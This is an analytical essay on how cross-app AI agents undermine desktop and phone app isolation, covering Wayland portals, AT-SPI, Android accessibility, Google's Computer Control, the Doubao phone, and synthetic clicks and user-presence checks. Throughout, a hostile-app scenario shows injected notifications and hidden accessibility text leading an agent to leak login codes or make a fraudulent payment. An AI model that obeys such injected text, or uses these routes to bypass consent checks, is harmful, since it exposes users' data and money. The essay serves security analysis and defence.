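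If the hostile notes app from the parcel errand ran as an ordinary Wayland client on a Linux PC, it could not take a screenshot of the text-message window or press its "send" button. On Windows, where the barrier depends on privilege level, it could do both.

This separation has limits even when no agent is involved. Under the OSnews article, one reader argued that programs running under the same account were never isolated, whatever the window system, because any of them can change the user's settings to interfere with the others. Another accepted this but replied that people do their banking on screen, and that reading another program's input or windows is much harder under Wayland. Each is right about a different kind of attacker. If the notes app has full access to the user's files, Wayland blocks only one of the ways it could attack other programs. If it runs in a sandbox such as Flatpak,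 a packaging system that confines apps, X11 leaves a large opening, and Wayland closes most of it.

Older programs are another exception. Wayland desktops run them through XWayland, an X server that displays its windows through the compositor. Cua's driver uses X11 methods on any app that has an X11 window, unless the user opts in to its native Wayland support.

### Asking through a portal

A cross-app agent has to see the screen and produce input, and an ordinary Wayland client can do neither outside its own windows. The approved way to do both is through a portal, a service that lets a program ask the desktop for something outside its sandbox. According to ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal*, developers designed portals for Flatpak apps, but any program can use them. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* documents the portal most relevant to these agents.

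1. The agent opens a session and selects the types of device it wants to control, from keyboard, pointer and touchscreen. If it selects none, the request covers all of them.
2. It may add a request to see the screen, and another for the clipboard.
3. It starts the session, and the desktop typically shows the user a dialog. The user chooses which devices to hand over and, if the agent asked, which monitor or window to share.
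4. The agent learns what the user allowed. The picture reaches it through PipeWire, a Linux service for video and audio streams, and it can begin sending input.

An agent can send input through the portal one event at a time or use libei, a library for emulated input. With libei, it connects to a server in the compositor and must then send all its input over that connection. This lets the compositor keep the agent's input separate from the user's. An X server does not separate XTEST input in any way that helps the receiving app.

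Support for libei depends on the desktop. *Tracking issue for portal support*, a list kept by its developers, shows finished work in GNOME's compositor and in XWayland, but no planned work for wlroots, a library that Sway and several other compositors are built on.

### Other ways to see and click

Some agent tools bypass the portal. Deskbrid uses different interfaces on each desktop, including GNOME's own remote-control interface and, on KDE, a combination of compositor commands and an input tool. Deskwright installs a GNOME Shell extension, which runs in the same process as the compositor, the one program that sees every window. computer-use-linux can use either the portal or /dev/uinput, a kernel facility that lets a program create a virtual keyboard or mouse. With uinput, the compositor receives the agent's keystrokes as if they came from hardware, and the user sees no portal dialog,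 although somebody must first give the program access to the device. *I Built a Wayland-Native AI Computer Use Server Because Nobody Else Did*, which describes a portal-based tool, dismisses a route of this kind as an improvised kernel-level shortcut that relies on trust.

Wayland's isolation of apps can also interfere with an agent's own precautions. codex-computer-use-linux, a plug-in for OpenAI's Codex, tells the agent to stay out of terminals, payment pages and password managers. But some compositors do not report which app has the focus, so the plug-in cannot always check, and the agent then has to judge from the image of the screen. The plug-in's makers call this blocking "best effort".

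### The accessibility bus

Linux has a second channel between programs, which Wayland does not control. Screen readers such as GNOME's Orca use AT-SPI, the Linux accessibility interface. Each app publishes a tree of its windows, labels and buttons on a message bus, and assistive software reads the tree and operates the controls. Sun first built AT-SPI in 2001, when nobody expected a desktop to run untrusted apps. *Modernizing Accessibility for Desktop Linux* (Campbell, 2024) says that AT-SPI "assumes trusted apps" and has no support for sandboxing.

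The 2015 message on browser sandboxing called the AT-SPI socket "a total sandbox escape", because a program with access to it could inspect the accessibility tree of any app and send that app keystrokes. Its writer saw no good choice, since allowing the connection defeated the sandbox and blocking it shut out people who use screen readers. The same finding is in the bug tracker for WebKit, the browser engine he was working on.

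The separation from the window system causes trouble for assistive software too. In *Modernizing accessibility for desktop Linux*, Brockmeier (2024) reported Campbell's explanation that Orca cannot verify whether an event comes from the app with the focus, since any app can claim to have it. An agent that relies on the bus to find out where it is typing has the same weakness, and a hostile app could mislead it by falsely claiming focus.

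Campbell has been building a replacement called Newton, in which apps send their accessibility trees to the compositor along with each picture. The compositor decides which assistive program receives them and which window has the focus. It can also withhold the whole channel from sandboxed apps. GNOME (2024) published his progress report that June, when Orca was "basically usable" with several apps that ran without Flatpak's usual exception for the accessibility bus. The code was still an unmerged prototype, and his contract was about to end. In the prototype, assistive software received information about a window only when that window gained the focus or the pointer entered it. Campbell noted that automated testing tools, which explore every window through AT-SPI, might need more. An agent looking for its next button in a background window might too.

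Agent developers still rely on the old interface, AT-SPI. Nous Research's *Computer Use*, the documentation for the Hermes agent, lists it as the source of the accessibility tree under both X11 and Wayland. An unsandboxed agent on a Wayland desktop therefore doesn't need screen-sharing permission to read the text and controls that apps publish through AT-SPI.

### How long a grant lasts and what it covers

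An agent may ask for its remote-control permission to last for one session, for as long as the program runs, or until the user revokes it. In the two longer cases, the portal gives the agent a restore token that the agent can present next time to skip the dialog. According to Flatpak's documentation, each token works only once, and the agent receives a new one after using it. If the user has withdrawn the permission or the shared window no longer exists, the dialog appears again.

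Real desktops have departed from these rules. In the KDE bug report *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots*, a user noted that GNOME and KDE both appeared to accept the same token repeatedly. More seriously, Szczygieł (2026) reported in March, in *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked*, that KDE Plasma 6.6.2 issued a working token even when the user had unticked the box that allowed it. Until the developers fixed this in May, users who thought they had allowed a single session had allowed later ones too.

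The user can share one window instead of a whole monitor, but the dialog may not make it obvious that this doesn't limit the agent's keyboard input to that window. Each keyboard call specifies a session, a key and whether the agent pressed or released it, but no window, so the keystroke goes to whatever has focus. Relative pointer movements don't specify a window either. An agent that sees only the shopping app could therefore type into another app if the focus moved there. *Persistent remote desktop sessions* describes GNOME's stored record as consisting of the shared streams, the permitted device types and two timestamps, with no list of apps that the agent may operate.

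Unlike Android's share menu, the remote desktop portal requires approval only from the user and the compositor, so the maker of a messaging app has no part in the decision.

### Where agents run in practice

Many agents don't run on the user's desktop. Anthropic's reference setup for developers gives Claude a virtual X11 display inside a sandboxed environment, and Bai and his colleagues ran their Ubuntu tasks on X11 in virtual machines. X11 lets the agent read and control every window on such a display, but this does little harm as long as the display holds nothing the user cares about, because the agent can't reach the user's own windows.

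Agents that work on the real desktop have been slower to adopt Wayland. In June, Bonacci (2026) announced in *Inside Linux computer-use* that Cua's driver could operate Linux apps in the background through AT-SPI and XTEST. The driver supported X11 and XWayland, with native Wayland in preview. Anthropic's desktop app reached Linux as a beta that month, but the beta left out computer use, according to *Claude Desktop on Linux*, a user's blog. *kwin-mcp*, a tool for KDE, instead starts a separate session of KDE's compositor for the agent. Because the tool owns that session, it can inject input there without a portal dialog.

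Staying with X11 is becoming harder. GNOME switched off its X11 session by default in version 49, released in September 2025, and KDE announced that November that Plasma 6.8 would offer only a Wayland session. Both desktops keep XWayland for older programs.

### Whether one grant brings X11 back

A remote desktop grant gives a program much of the access that X11 gave every program. The largest difference is that the program still cannot record what the user types.

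| What a program can do | Any trusted program on X11 | Ordinary program on Wayland | Program with a remote desktop grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| See other programs' windows | Yes | No | The monitor or window the user shares |
| Click and type in them | Yes | No | Yes, with the devices the user allows |
| Record the user's keystrokes | Yes | No | Not through this grant |
| Read and operate controls through AT-SPI | Yes | Yes, unless a sandbox prevents it | The same as without the grant |
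| Must ask the user | No | Has nothing to ask for | At the start, and perhaps never again |

If the user shares a full monitor and the keyboard with an agent, Wayland's limit on what a program can see does little to restrict it, since the agent can switch windows and look at each in turn. The agent would miss a password that appears as dots, which an X11 program could capture key by key. Otherwise, it would have about the same reach in the parcel errand as an agent on X11.

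Under Wayland, only the agent receives the access that the user grants, whereas under X11 ordinary programs already have it. The notes app still cannot send a keystroke to the text-message app, so it would have to get the agent to act on its behalf. Under X11 it could do this directly, so an agent there adds little to what hostile programs can already do. On a Wayland desktop that also sandboxes its apps, the agent may be the only program that can carry a login code from one window to another, which makes "breach of app isolation" a fairer description there than among ordinary Windows programs.

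## Which isolation guarantees a cross-app agent bypasses

Phones separate apps more thoroughly than most Windows and Linux desktops do, so a cross-app agent can undo more separation on a phone. App isolation combines several guarantees, and an agent affects some of them much more than others. The table below covers seven of them on an Android phone whose user has let the agent read and operate every app. A guarantee "holds in form only" when the system's checks all still work but the outcome they are meant to prevent can happen anyway.

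| Guarantee | With the agent | Path in the parcel errand |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory and files: no app opens another's stored data | Holds | The notes app cannot open the message database, and neither can the agent |
| Per-app permissions: an app gets contacts, text messages or location only if the user allows it | Holds in form only | The notes app has no permission for text messages, but the agent reads a login code on the screen and types it into a note |
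| Approved channels: data passes between apps only in ways both developers accept | Holds in form only | The agent types the delivery time into a message without using the share menu |
| Secrecy of the display: no app sees another's windows | Fails, except for protected windows | The agent's screenshot of the message list includes the bank's login code |
| Integrity of input: no app presses another's buttons | Fails | The agent presses "send" |
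| Network limits: an app without network access sends nothing out | Holds in form only | The notes app is offline, but its notification leads the agent to open a web address that contains the code |
| Records of who acted: the system can tell which party made a request | Holds in form only | The message history shows a text from the user, with no trace of the agent or the notification |

The notes app gains no permissions of its own in any of these rows, so the damage depends on whether it can influence the agent.

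### Files and permissions

Reading the screen does not let an agent open another app's files. Someone who steers the agent can take what an app displays, but not encryption keys or stored passwords that it never displays. To copy a long conversation, the agent would have to scroll through all of it.

However, the agent also makes its own copies of an app's data, and that app's sandbox does not protect them. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack in which a hostile app with a storage permission tampers with the screenshots that some agents keep in shared storage. The hostile app could presumably read the screenshots too. Another of their attacks steals data without needing any permission.

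Cross-app agents weaken permissions more. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested two Android agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, which rely mainly on the accessibility interface. In separate tasks, the agents had to summarise the day's calendar, review recent notifications and report everything stored about a contact called "Mom", including the notes field. An ordinary app would need a different permission for each task. The agents needed none of the three because the information was on the screen. An agent can also learn the user's location without the location permission whenever a map or delivery app shows it.

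Refusing the notes app a permission also protects the user less once an agent can read the data and type it into a note. An agent that can press any button might even press "Allow" when the notes app asks for access to text messages, giving the app a lasting permission of its own, unless Android blocks software taps on that dialog.

### Channels between apps

Sharing data through Android's share menu requires consent from the user, both apps' developers and the platform. When an agent instead reads a delivery time in one app and types it into another, the user has agreed to the task, but neither developer has agreed to the transfer.

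Google now offers official versions of both arrangements. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) introduced early tools for connecting apps to assistants such as Gemini. One of them, AppFunctions, lets a developer publish specific functions for agents to call. The shopping app could publish a function that returns the status of one order, and the text-message app a function that sends one message. An agent limited to these functions would never see the login codes. Computer Control instead lets an assistant operate an app through its screen, with no work from the app's developer. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, the developer is in control with AppFunctions, and the assistant is in control with Computer Control.

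An agent acts with developers' consent when it calls functions they have published, but not when it operates their apps through the screen. If few developers publish functions, agents will have to use the screen for most tasks, so the share menu's guarantee depends partly on how much work developers are willing to do.

### The screen and the buttons

According to *受限的屏幕读取*, the Android Open Source Project's page on restricted screen reading, privileged apps could capture the screen silently up to Android 9. Since Android 10, silent capture has required a signature permission, which Android gives only to apps signed with the same certificate as the system. Any other app has to show the user a dialog every time it starts capturing, and the user cannot turn this dialog off.

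An accessibility service gets around much of this because, once the user enables it, it can read and operate any app without a dialog each time. It may also receive text that the user can't see. Deivasigamani and colleagues built a test app that displayed harmless content and put an extra sentence only in its accessibility data, where an agent would find it. Users therefore can't check everything the agent reads by watching the screen while it works.

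A cross-app agent more clearly bypasses the integrity of input. Developers normally assume that the person holding the phone pressed the button, but an agent's tap has the same effect as a person's unless the app checks that a person is present.

### Network limits and records

On Android, an app needs a permission to use the network, though the system grants it at installation without asking the user. Suppose the notes app never requested it. The app can still leak data by getting its text in front of the agent, which can go online. The same gap affects harmless apps. Even if a developer deliberately kept a diary app offline, an agent that uses a remote model sends the diary's pages to a company's server when it takes screenshots of them.

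Records of who acted also become less informative. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, built test agents that read other apps through Android's accessibility interface and act through AppFunctions. Android still correctly identifies the agent as the caller, but this does not show where the content of the call came from. Text that the agent copied from an advertisement arrives under the same identity as text that the user dictated.

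The accessibility data names the app displaying each piece of text, so an agent could tell the notes app's text from the shopping app's, but it cannot always tell one website from another. Ahn and Lee displayed a web page that embedded a second page from a different address. The browser had both addresses, but the accessibility data they inspected named only the app showing the page. Even the app's name can mislead, because a text-message app displays text written by strangers.

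### Counting the pairs

The number of apps an agent can reach matters more than it may seem. Suppose the phone has 40 apps. Data could pass from any of them to any of the other 39, and passing from A to B is different from passing from B to A, which gives

40 × 39 = 1,560 one-way pairs.

The sandbox blocks data from passing between two apps unless they have an approved channel. An agent that can read and act in all 40 apps can carry data between any two of them by reading it in one and typing it into the other.

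More generally, if the agent can read *r* apps and act in *w* apps, and *b* apps are in both groups, it connects *r* × *w* − *b* pairs. For the full phone, this is 40 × 40 − 40, again 1,560. The parcel errand needs one pair, because the agent reads one app and acts in another. If the user approves both apps for reading and acting, the agent connects two pairs.

Blocking only the banking app out of 40 apps leaves 39 × 38 = 1,482 ordered pairs, a reduction of 5%. Halving the number of apps to 20 leaves 380 pairs, about a quarter of the original number. Short lists of approved apps therefore remove far more pairs than lists of forbidden ones.

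These figures are counts of possible paths between apps, and a path involving a banking app matters more than one between two games. Even without an agent, a phone doesn't completely isolate apps from each other, since any app can open a link in the browser. The count also leaves out anything carried over between sessions, although an agent's memory can link apps it uses on different days.

### Accessibility abuse before agents

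Researchers warned about the accessibility route long before AI agents used it. In *A11y Attacks* (2014), Jang and others examined accessibility interfaces on four operating systems and showed that attackers could use them to bypass security mechanisms. *Cloak and Dagger* (2017) combined two Android permissions, the accessibility service and the right to draw over other apps. A hostile app with both could change what was on the screen and operate the apps underneath, which Ahn and Lee summarise as near-complete control of the loop between what users see and what they do.

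Two of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues use the same permission to draw over other apps, but they target the agent by putting text on the screen that a model can read and a person is unlikely to notice.

Google tried in 2017 to restrict which apps could use the accessibility service. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* recounts that Google retreated after strong objections from developers with legitimate uses, then returned to the idea once it had alternatives to recommend. From November 2021, Google required apps built for Android 12 that used the service to declare that use and get approval from Google Play, its app store. Apps designed for disabled people may declare themselves accessibility tools and skip an extra consent step. A 2024 version of Google's rules states that assistants, automation tools and password managers do not qualify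 as accessibility tools.

Google Play's current rules forbid using Android's accessibility service to let an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". This almost exactly describes a cross-app agent that uses the service. The rules still allow automation that follows a fixed script written by a person. Google (2025) announced this wording in October 2025, to take effect the following January, because it said autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge. But the rule covers only apps in Google's store, and Android users can install apps from elsewhere.

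Android 17 adds an optional technical barrier. In a test version, Advanced Protection Mode, which resembles Apple's Lockdown Mode, blocked every app except declared accessibility tools from using the accessibility API, according to ThaiCERT's *Android 17 Enhances Security by Restricting Accessibility API Access* (March 2026). Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* warned that automation tools, launchers and customisation apps would lose functions. A developer could falsely declare an app to be an accessibility tool, because the declaration is in the app's own metadata. The mode also blocks installation from unknown sources, so most false claims would have to get past Google Play's review.

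### What an agent needs on each system

| Route | Who can use it | What the user approves | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android accessibility service | Any developer, within Google Play's rules if the app is in that store | A switch in the settings | Every app, except fields hidden from the service |
| Android INJECT_EVENTS permission | System components, normally from the phone's maker | Whatever the maker chooses to ask | Taps and typing in every app |
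| Android Computer Control | Preinstalled assistants on an approved list | A system dialog | Up to six named apps per session |
| macOS Accessibility and Screen Recording | Any developer | Two settings | Every app |
| iOS | No outside developer | Nothing to approve | The agent's own app |

Computer Control is Google's attempt at a narrower grant. As Google's *Android Computer Control* sets out, the process has four steps.

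1. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps. Only one session can run at a time.
2. Android asks the user to let the assistant operate those apps.
3. The apps run on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text.
4. The assistant can return control to the user, for example to confirm a payment, and the user can also take over.

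Six apps make 30 one-way pairs, about 2% of the 1,560. The parcel errand would need only the shopping and text-message apps, and limiting the session to those two would stop the agent from typing a login code into the notes app. It could still read the codes in the text-message app and send one to the wrong person. Google does not say whether a notification from the notes app could appear on the virtual display.

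Few developers can use this route. Android Authority reported that an assistant's signing certificate must be on a list built into the operating system. 9to5Google found the setting in a test version of Android 16 on the Pixel 10 but not the Pixel 9, and it supported only the Google app. The choices were "Always allow", "Ask every time" (the default) and "Don't allow". Google thus bars third-party agents in its store from using the broad accessibility route, while giving its own assistant a narrower one. There are good security reasons for this, but it also benefits Google commercially.

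On a Mac, outside developers can still get broad access through the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions that Claude and Codex use. Android's accessibility service combines both powers in one switch. The Mac separates them, but a program with the Accessibility permission can also read text and controls in other apps' windows. Neither permission limits the agent to particular apps, so Anthropic and OpenAI, not macOS, enforce the app-by-app approvals in Claude and Codex. macOS also protects the Documents folder, but an agent without access to that folder can still see a document that is open in another app.

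Apple gives outside developers no permission that would let an iPhone app press buttons in another app. Meta's assistant Muse could not read Signal messages on an iPhone, which is consistent with this. All seven guarantees therefore hold against an ordinary iPhone app, but this leaves cross-app agents to Apple and its assistant, Siri.

### The Doubao phone

The Nubia M153, a ZTE phone for developers and industry professionals, went on sale in China in December 2025. Its built-in assistant, Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had system-level access and could book, order and reply to messages across apps. Several large apps soon stopped working normally on the phone. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that Doubao held INJECT_EVENTS, a permission that phone makers usually reserve for their own system components. One expert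 told Li, Lv and Zheng that the assistant had in effect become part of the operating system.

Users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging and payments app, logged them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. The apps of two large banks prompted them to disable the assistant. According to Lawfare, the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay also blocked the phone. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and that the phone may have triggered its security controls. If so, some apps can detect an agent's taps, or something about the phone that produces them, without help from Android.

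ByteDance replied that the assistant used the permission only with explicit consent and would not make payments or confirm the user's identity. It then restricted the assistant further. China Daily (2025) reported that ByteDance promised adjustments in certain scenarios while calling for protection of users' right to use AI. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) lists the restricted areas as finance, rewards and gaming.

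On the day of the launch, a Chinese standards committee published guidelines that forbid agents to get around other apps' verification by imitating a user. The committee calls for dual authorization, presumably from the user and the app, but accepts that building it will take time. Dual authorization would restore one of the consents the share menu requires. Until it is in place, the phone's maker can give the agent access to every app, and an app that objects can only refuse to run.

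### How apps can shield themselves

A developer has three main defences. The first is a protected window, which Android leaves out of ordinary screenshots and recordings. After Doubao was accused in videos of capturing banks' secure keyboards, ByteDance said the assistant used Android's standard screenshot function and could not see protected windows, according to GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025). Lawfare reports a viral video in which a user's bank balance was visible. Both accounts could be true if the bank protected its keyboard but not the page with the balance.

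The accusation also shows a limit of this defence. A phone's maker could give an assistant CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT, an Android permission for capturing protected content. ByteDance denied capturing such content, but an app developer has no easy way to check. The protection covers only a window's image, so an accessibility service may still be able to read its text. It also doesn't cover the same content outside the window, such as in the notifications from which Muse read Signal messages.

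The second defence hides fields from accessibility services. A developer marks part of a screen as sensitive, and Android then lets only declared accessibility tools interact with it, as Microsoft's *View.AccessibilityDataSensitiveYes Field* states. A screen reader can still use the marked part, but an agent that has honestly declared itself an assistant cannot. With Android 16, Google promoted this to developers as a one-line defence against apps that read passwords and inject touches, although Google's *API Diff Specification* (2023) lists the function among the additions for Android 14.

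This mark restricts accessibility services, so by its wording it does not affect an agent that works from screenshots, including one that uses Computer Control. A protected window has the opposite weakness, so a text-message app would need both protections on a login code. The agent could then open the app for the parcel errand without seeing the bank's codes there, which would close much of the gap left when the user denies the agent access only to the banking app. The code could still appear in a notification, and the developer would have to tell login codes from ordinary messages.

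The third defence is for an app to detect suspicious software and refuse to run, but criminals have found ways around it. *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (2026) describes FjordPhantom, malware that runs a genuine banking app inside a container it controls. It intercepts and alters the exchanges between the app and Android, so the app's checks may get false results. It can then use a malicious accessibility service to read what the user enters or inject touches. Refusing to run works better against a legitimate agent, which would not tamper with the app's checks. The user then has to choose between the agent and the app, as owners of the Doubao phone found with WeChat.

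## Whether a click still shows that a person meant it

Apps and operating systems often take a click or a keystroke as a sign of what the user wants. A browser opens a new window because someone clicked on the page, and a phone lets an app use the camera because someone tapped "Allow". A user-presence check is meant to show that a person, not a program, made such a request. These checks measure different things, and a cross-app agent easily passes some but cannot pass others.

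### Why systems treat a gesture as consent

A system that isolates its apps still needs a way for users to show what they want to let through. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues criticised the two usual ways of asking. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions at installation and granted them permanently, although studies had found that users paid little attention to the lists. Apple's and Microsoft's systems interrupted the user with a dialog. A dialog seems pointless to people who have just asked for the thing it mentions, so they learn to dismiss it unread.

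Their alternative was to infer permission from what the user was already doing. Someone who presses a camera button in an app presumably wants a photo, so the press itself can grant access to the camera.

1. The app embeds a button that belongs to the system, called an access control gadget. The app chooses where the button goes but cannot alter its appearance beyond a few fixed options.
2. The kernel activates the button only once it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. A hostile app therefore cannot cover it with a misleading label, or slip it under a finger that is already coming down.
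3. The user presses the button. The kernel accepts input only from physical devices such as a touchscreen or keyboard, and no app can generate input for another.
4. A privileged program that controls the camera takes one picture and hands it to the app, which never gets access to the camera itself.

Roesner and her co-authors reviewed 631 known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Among those that involved access to the user's data and devices, their design would have eliminated 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. They also surveyed 186 people, most of whom believed that an app could not use the camera or send text messages before they pressed the relevant button. Location was the exception, since most thought that an app could get it without a press, though most also thought that it should need one. Of 100 popular Android apps, only five needed permanent access to anything of this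 kind. *Overhaul*, by Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, extended the idea to traditional desktops with input-driven access control.

Even in this design, a genuine press does not prove intent. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a malicious game that uses location buttons as the circles on a tic-tac-toe board, so players press them without meaning to share their location.

A cross-app agent removes the guarantee in the third step, because it works by producing input for other apps. It also blurs the distinction between interactive and background use. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that separate dialogs may be unnecessary where an app mostly uses a resource right after a user interaction, but that background use should need its own authorization. When an agent taps through an app while its user makes dinner, the activity registers as interactive in the app,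 even though for the user it is happening in the background.

### Five checks

| What the check establishes | Where it occurs | Whether an agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| An input event arrived | Any ordinary button | Yes |
| The event bears a mark of genuineness | Browser activation rules | Yes, if the agent clicks through the operating system |
| The event landed on a fully visible button | The 200-millisecond rule | Yes, unless the system also refuses synthetic input |
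| The event landed on a surface that other software cannot reach | The Windows secure desktop | No, without the UIAccess exemption for assistive software |
| A person touched a security key or gave a fingerprint | WebAuthn | No, though a person may approve what the agent has prepared |

Under the HTML standard, WHATWG's *User interaction*, browsers let a page use certain features that could annoy people, such as opening pop-ups or vibrating the phone, only if the user has interacted with the page. The standard tracks interaction in two main ways. "Sticky activation" means the user has interacted with the page at least once, and it never lapses. "Transient activation" means the user did so recently, and it should last at most a few seconds. Some features use up transient activation, so that one click cannot open many windows.

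According to Mozilla's *Sticky activation*, pressing a mouse button, lifting a finger from the screen and pressing most keys all count as user activation. Moving the mouse and turning its wheel do not, because people do these without intending anything. Chrome lets a click count for five seconds, according to *Browser Basics User Gestures* (2020), a browser engineer's post on the blog text/plain. *The User Activation API*, from Safari's WebKit developers, explains that each browser engine sets its own period and that pages cannot read the timer.

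The blog post calls requiring a user gesture one of the weakest protections against abusive sites, and the simplest to build. A single gesture can unlock many features, including one that lets the password manager fill in a password where the page's code can read it. A hostile site can also ask for a harmless-looking click and use it for something the user would have refused.

The browser treats a click as genuine only if the event's "isTrusted" attribute is true. If a script in a page calls the function that clicks a button, the browser sets that attribute to false. An agent that moves the pointer through the operating system sends its input from outside the browser, so its clicks should count as genuine. The rule was written to stop websites from acting without a user, and it still does so when an agent is running.

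An agent can also easily find a fully visible button. The 200-millisecond delay gives a person time to notice that something has changed, but an agent may choose its click from a screenshot several seconds old. If a button appeared at that spot after the screenshot, it would already be active when the agent clicked, and the agent would press it without having seen it.

Windows instead relies on where the request appears. When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows by default shows the request on the secure desktop, which is separate from the one where the user's programs run. In documentation from the Vista period, Microsoft explains that the consent dialog is closed to other processes "so that malicious software cannot simulate user input". An ordinary agent therefore cannot click to approve the request. The same documentation describes an exception for programs with UIAccess.

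An administrator can weaken the arrangement further with a policy that lets UIAccess programs move some of these requests back to the normal desktop. Microsoft leaves the policy off by default and warns that it makes communication between the dialog and the application easier for a malicious program to intercept. The policy is mainly used for remote assistance, where a helper operates someone else's computer over a network. Without it, the helper's session pauses whenever a request for administrator rights appears, and the person at the machine has to answer.

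That is a useful precedent for agents. As with an agent, the user has invited the helper in and can watch the work, but Microsoft does not treat the invitation as consent to the most dangerous step. However, the secure desktop protects requests for administrator rights, not actions within ordinary apps, such as pressing "pay" in a shopping app.

### Synthetic clicks on the Mac

Apple needed several attempts to make permission prompts reject clicks that came from software. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, described the early history in Objective-See's *Synthetic Reality* (2018). In 2011, the malware DevilRobber dismissed the prompt that guards the keychain, where a Mac keeps passwords. The adware Genieo clicked "Allow" to install its own browser extension. Apple had designed these prompts for only the user to answer, but any program that could click could answer them too.

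Apple first protected particular prompts. macOS High Sierra, released in 2017, blocked clicks on the keychain prompt from programs that didn't have permission to control the computer. Wardle found a way around this, and Apple fixed it in a supplemental update. In 2018 he reported that the prompts for location, contacts and calendars still accepted software clicks. He had also found a flaw that let a program approve a kernel extension (code that runs inside the core of the operating system), a step Apple had introduced to require a person's approval.

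In both the 2017 bypass and the kernel extension flaw, macOS treated a program's click as its own, and the protected prompts accepted it because they trusted clicks from the operating system. Like Hardy's compiler, macOS used its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

In macOS Mojave (2018), Apple reversed its default and began ignoring synthetic input everywhere unless the user had given the program permission to produce it. Wardle expected this to break plenty of legitimate software but called it "clearly the right approach". However, Mojave exempted a list of existing applications, and in 2019 Wardle showed that it did not properly verify that a program on the list was unmodified. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Can Bypass macOS Security Features With Synthetic Clicks* (2019) quotes him as saying that Apple "has struggled to prevent synthetic click attacks". He considered many of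 its patches incomplete.

Malware has to bypass Mojave's rule, but an agent such as Claude or Codex only needs the user to switch on the Accessibility permission. That permission records that the user allowed the program to click, but not whether the user wanted a particular click or a web page suggested it to the agent.

### Security keys and fingerprints

The strongest checks require something that software cannot do by moving a pointer. WebAuthn is the web standard behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a pair of cryptographic keys. A phone, a computer or a small USB device called a security key holds the secret key. WebAuthn's third version became final on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026).

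The draft that W3C (2025), the body responsible for web standards, published the year before describes a login in these steps.

1. The website sends a request that includes random bytes from its server, known as a challenge.
2. The device that holds the key asks the user for a gesture, such as a fingerprint, a PIN or a press of a button.
3. The device signs a response with the secret key. Only the site that registered the key can use it.
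4. The server checks the signature against the public half of the key.

W3C describes the result as proof of the "presence and consent of the user" who registered the key. But a press on a security key shows only that somebody was there, while a fingerprint or PIN also ties the gesture to the person who set up the key. In one of W3C's examples, an employee has to press the button on a blinking key and then enter a PIN. A site has to ask for this second step, called user verification. W3C's sample code requests it as "preferred", which, according to a comment in the code, is the default and means that verification is used if possible. A bank that needs to know it is dealing with the account holder should require user verification.

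An agent that produces clicks and keystrokes cannot touch a fingerprint sensor or a USB key. A PIN offers less assurance because it is typed, so its strength depends on keeping it from the agent and on where the prompt appears. The standard also allows the secret key to be kept in ordinary software on a general-purpose computer, in which case the check can be no stronger than the computer's other defences.

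### Whether the instruction is the intent

Apps normally treat a button press as evidence that a person was there, saw the button and wanted what it does. Critics of agents can argue that an agent's click triggers the same event but isn't evidence of any of these things. The user may be in another room and may never have seen the button. A model chose it after reading everything on the screen, including text written by strangers, so the click shows only that a program with permission to click did so.

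Defenders of delegation can reply that the user's instruction expresses intent, often more clearly than a click does. An instruction to "pay the courier's three-dollar fee" is more specific than a tap on a button labelled "Continue". Gestures were never conclusive evidence of intent either, as the tic-tac-toe example shows.

The 2012 design already allowed users to consent in advance. Roesner and colleagues proposed buttons for scheduling access, which could let an app send a monthly text about the rent, for example. Their survey described an app that sends a text in response to a missed call. Of the respondents, 74% thought the app should be able to send texts only when a call had been missed, and 62% wrongly believed that Android already limited it in this way. People seem to accept advance consent but expect the system to hold the app to the condition they set.

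*AC4A* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, shows how an instruction could acquire such limits. A user might ask to give the agent access to the July calendar so that it can see the schedule. A language model converts this request into a formal permission that a program can enforce, and the user can review and change it before it takes effect. The system logs every access along with the permission that allowed or blocked it, and after a refusal it shows what was missing. But the user has to keep track of the permissions. If one covers a whole year and another covers October, deleting the October permission changes nothing, because the yearly one still gives the agent access.

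A user who gives an agent a clear instruction has expressed an intention, even if a machine carries it out. But the instruction stays with the agent, and the app receives only the tap. The tap could still be evidence of what the user meant if the instruction covered the action and something other than the model checked that it did. With most agents that click on a screen, neither condition is certain to hold.

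### A payment in the parcel errand

Suppose the shopping app won't show a delivery time until somebody pays the courier a redelivery fee of $3. The agent presses "Pay" in each of these cases:

- The user had asked it to pay the $3 fee and text the friend the new time.
- The user had asked only for the text. The agent pays because it cannot get the delivery time otherwise.
- The user had asked only for the text. The hostile notes app posts a notification claiming that the courier now requires $300 through a different payment page, and the agent pays there.

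In the first case, the user intended the payment as fully as if they had pressed the button. A rule that rejected every software click would block that payment and shut out people who need software to press buttons for them. In the second case, the instruction doesn't show whether the user wanted the fee paid. Some users would be glad to have it paid, and others would be annoyed. In the third case, nothing the user said called for the payment.

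The payment app cannot tell these three cases apart, because in each one it receives a tap on a visible button and the first three checks in the table pass. The critics are right that the tap is no longer evidence of what the user wants. The defenders are right about the first case, but showing this requires looking at the instruction, which the app cannot do.

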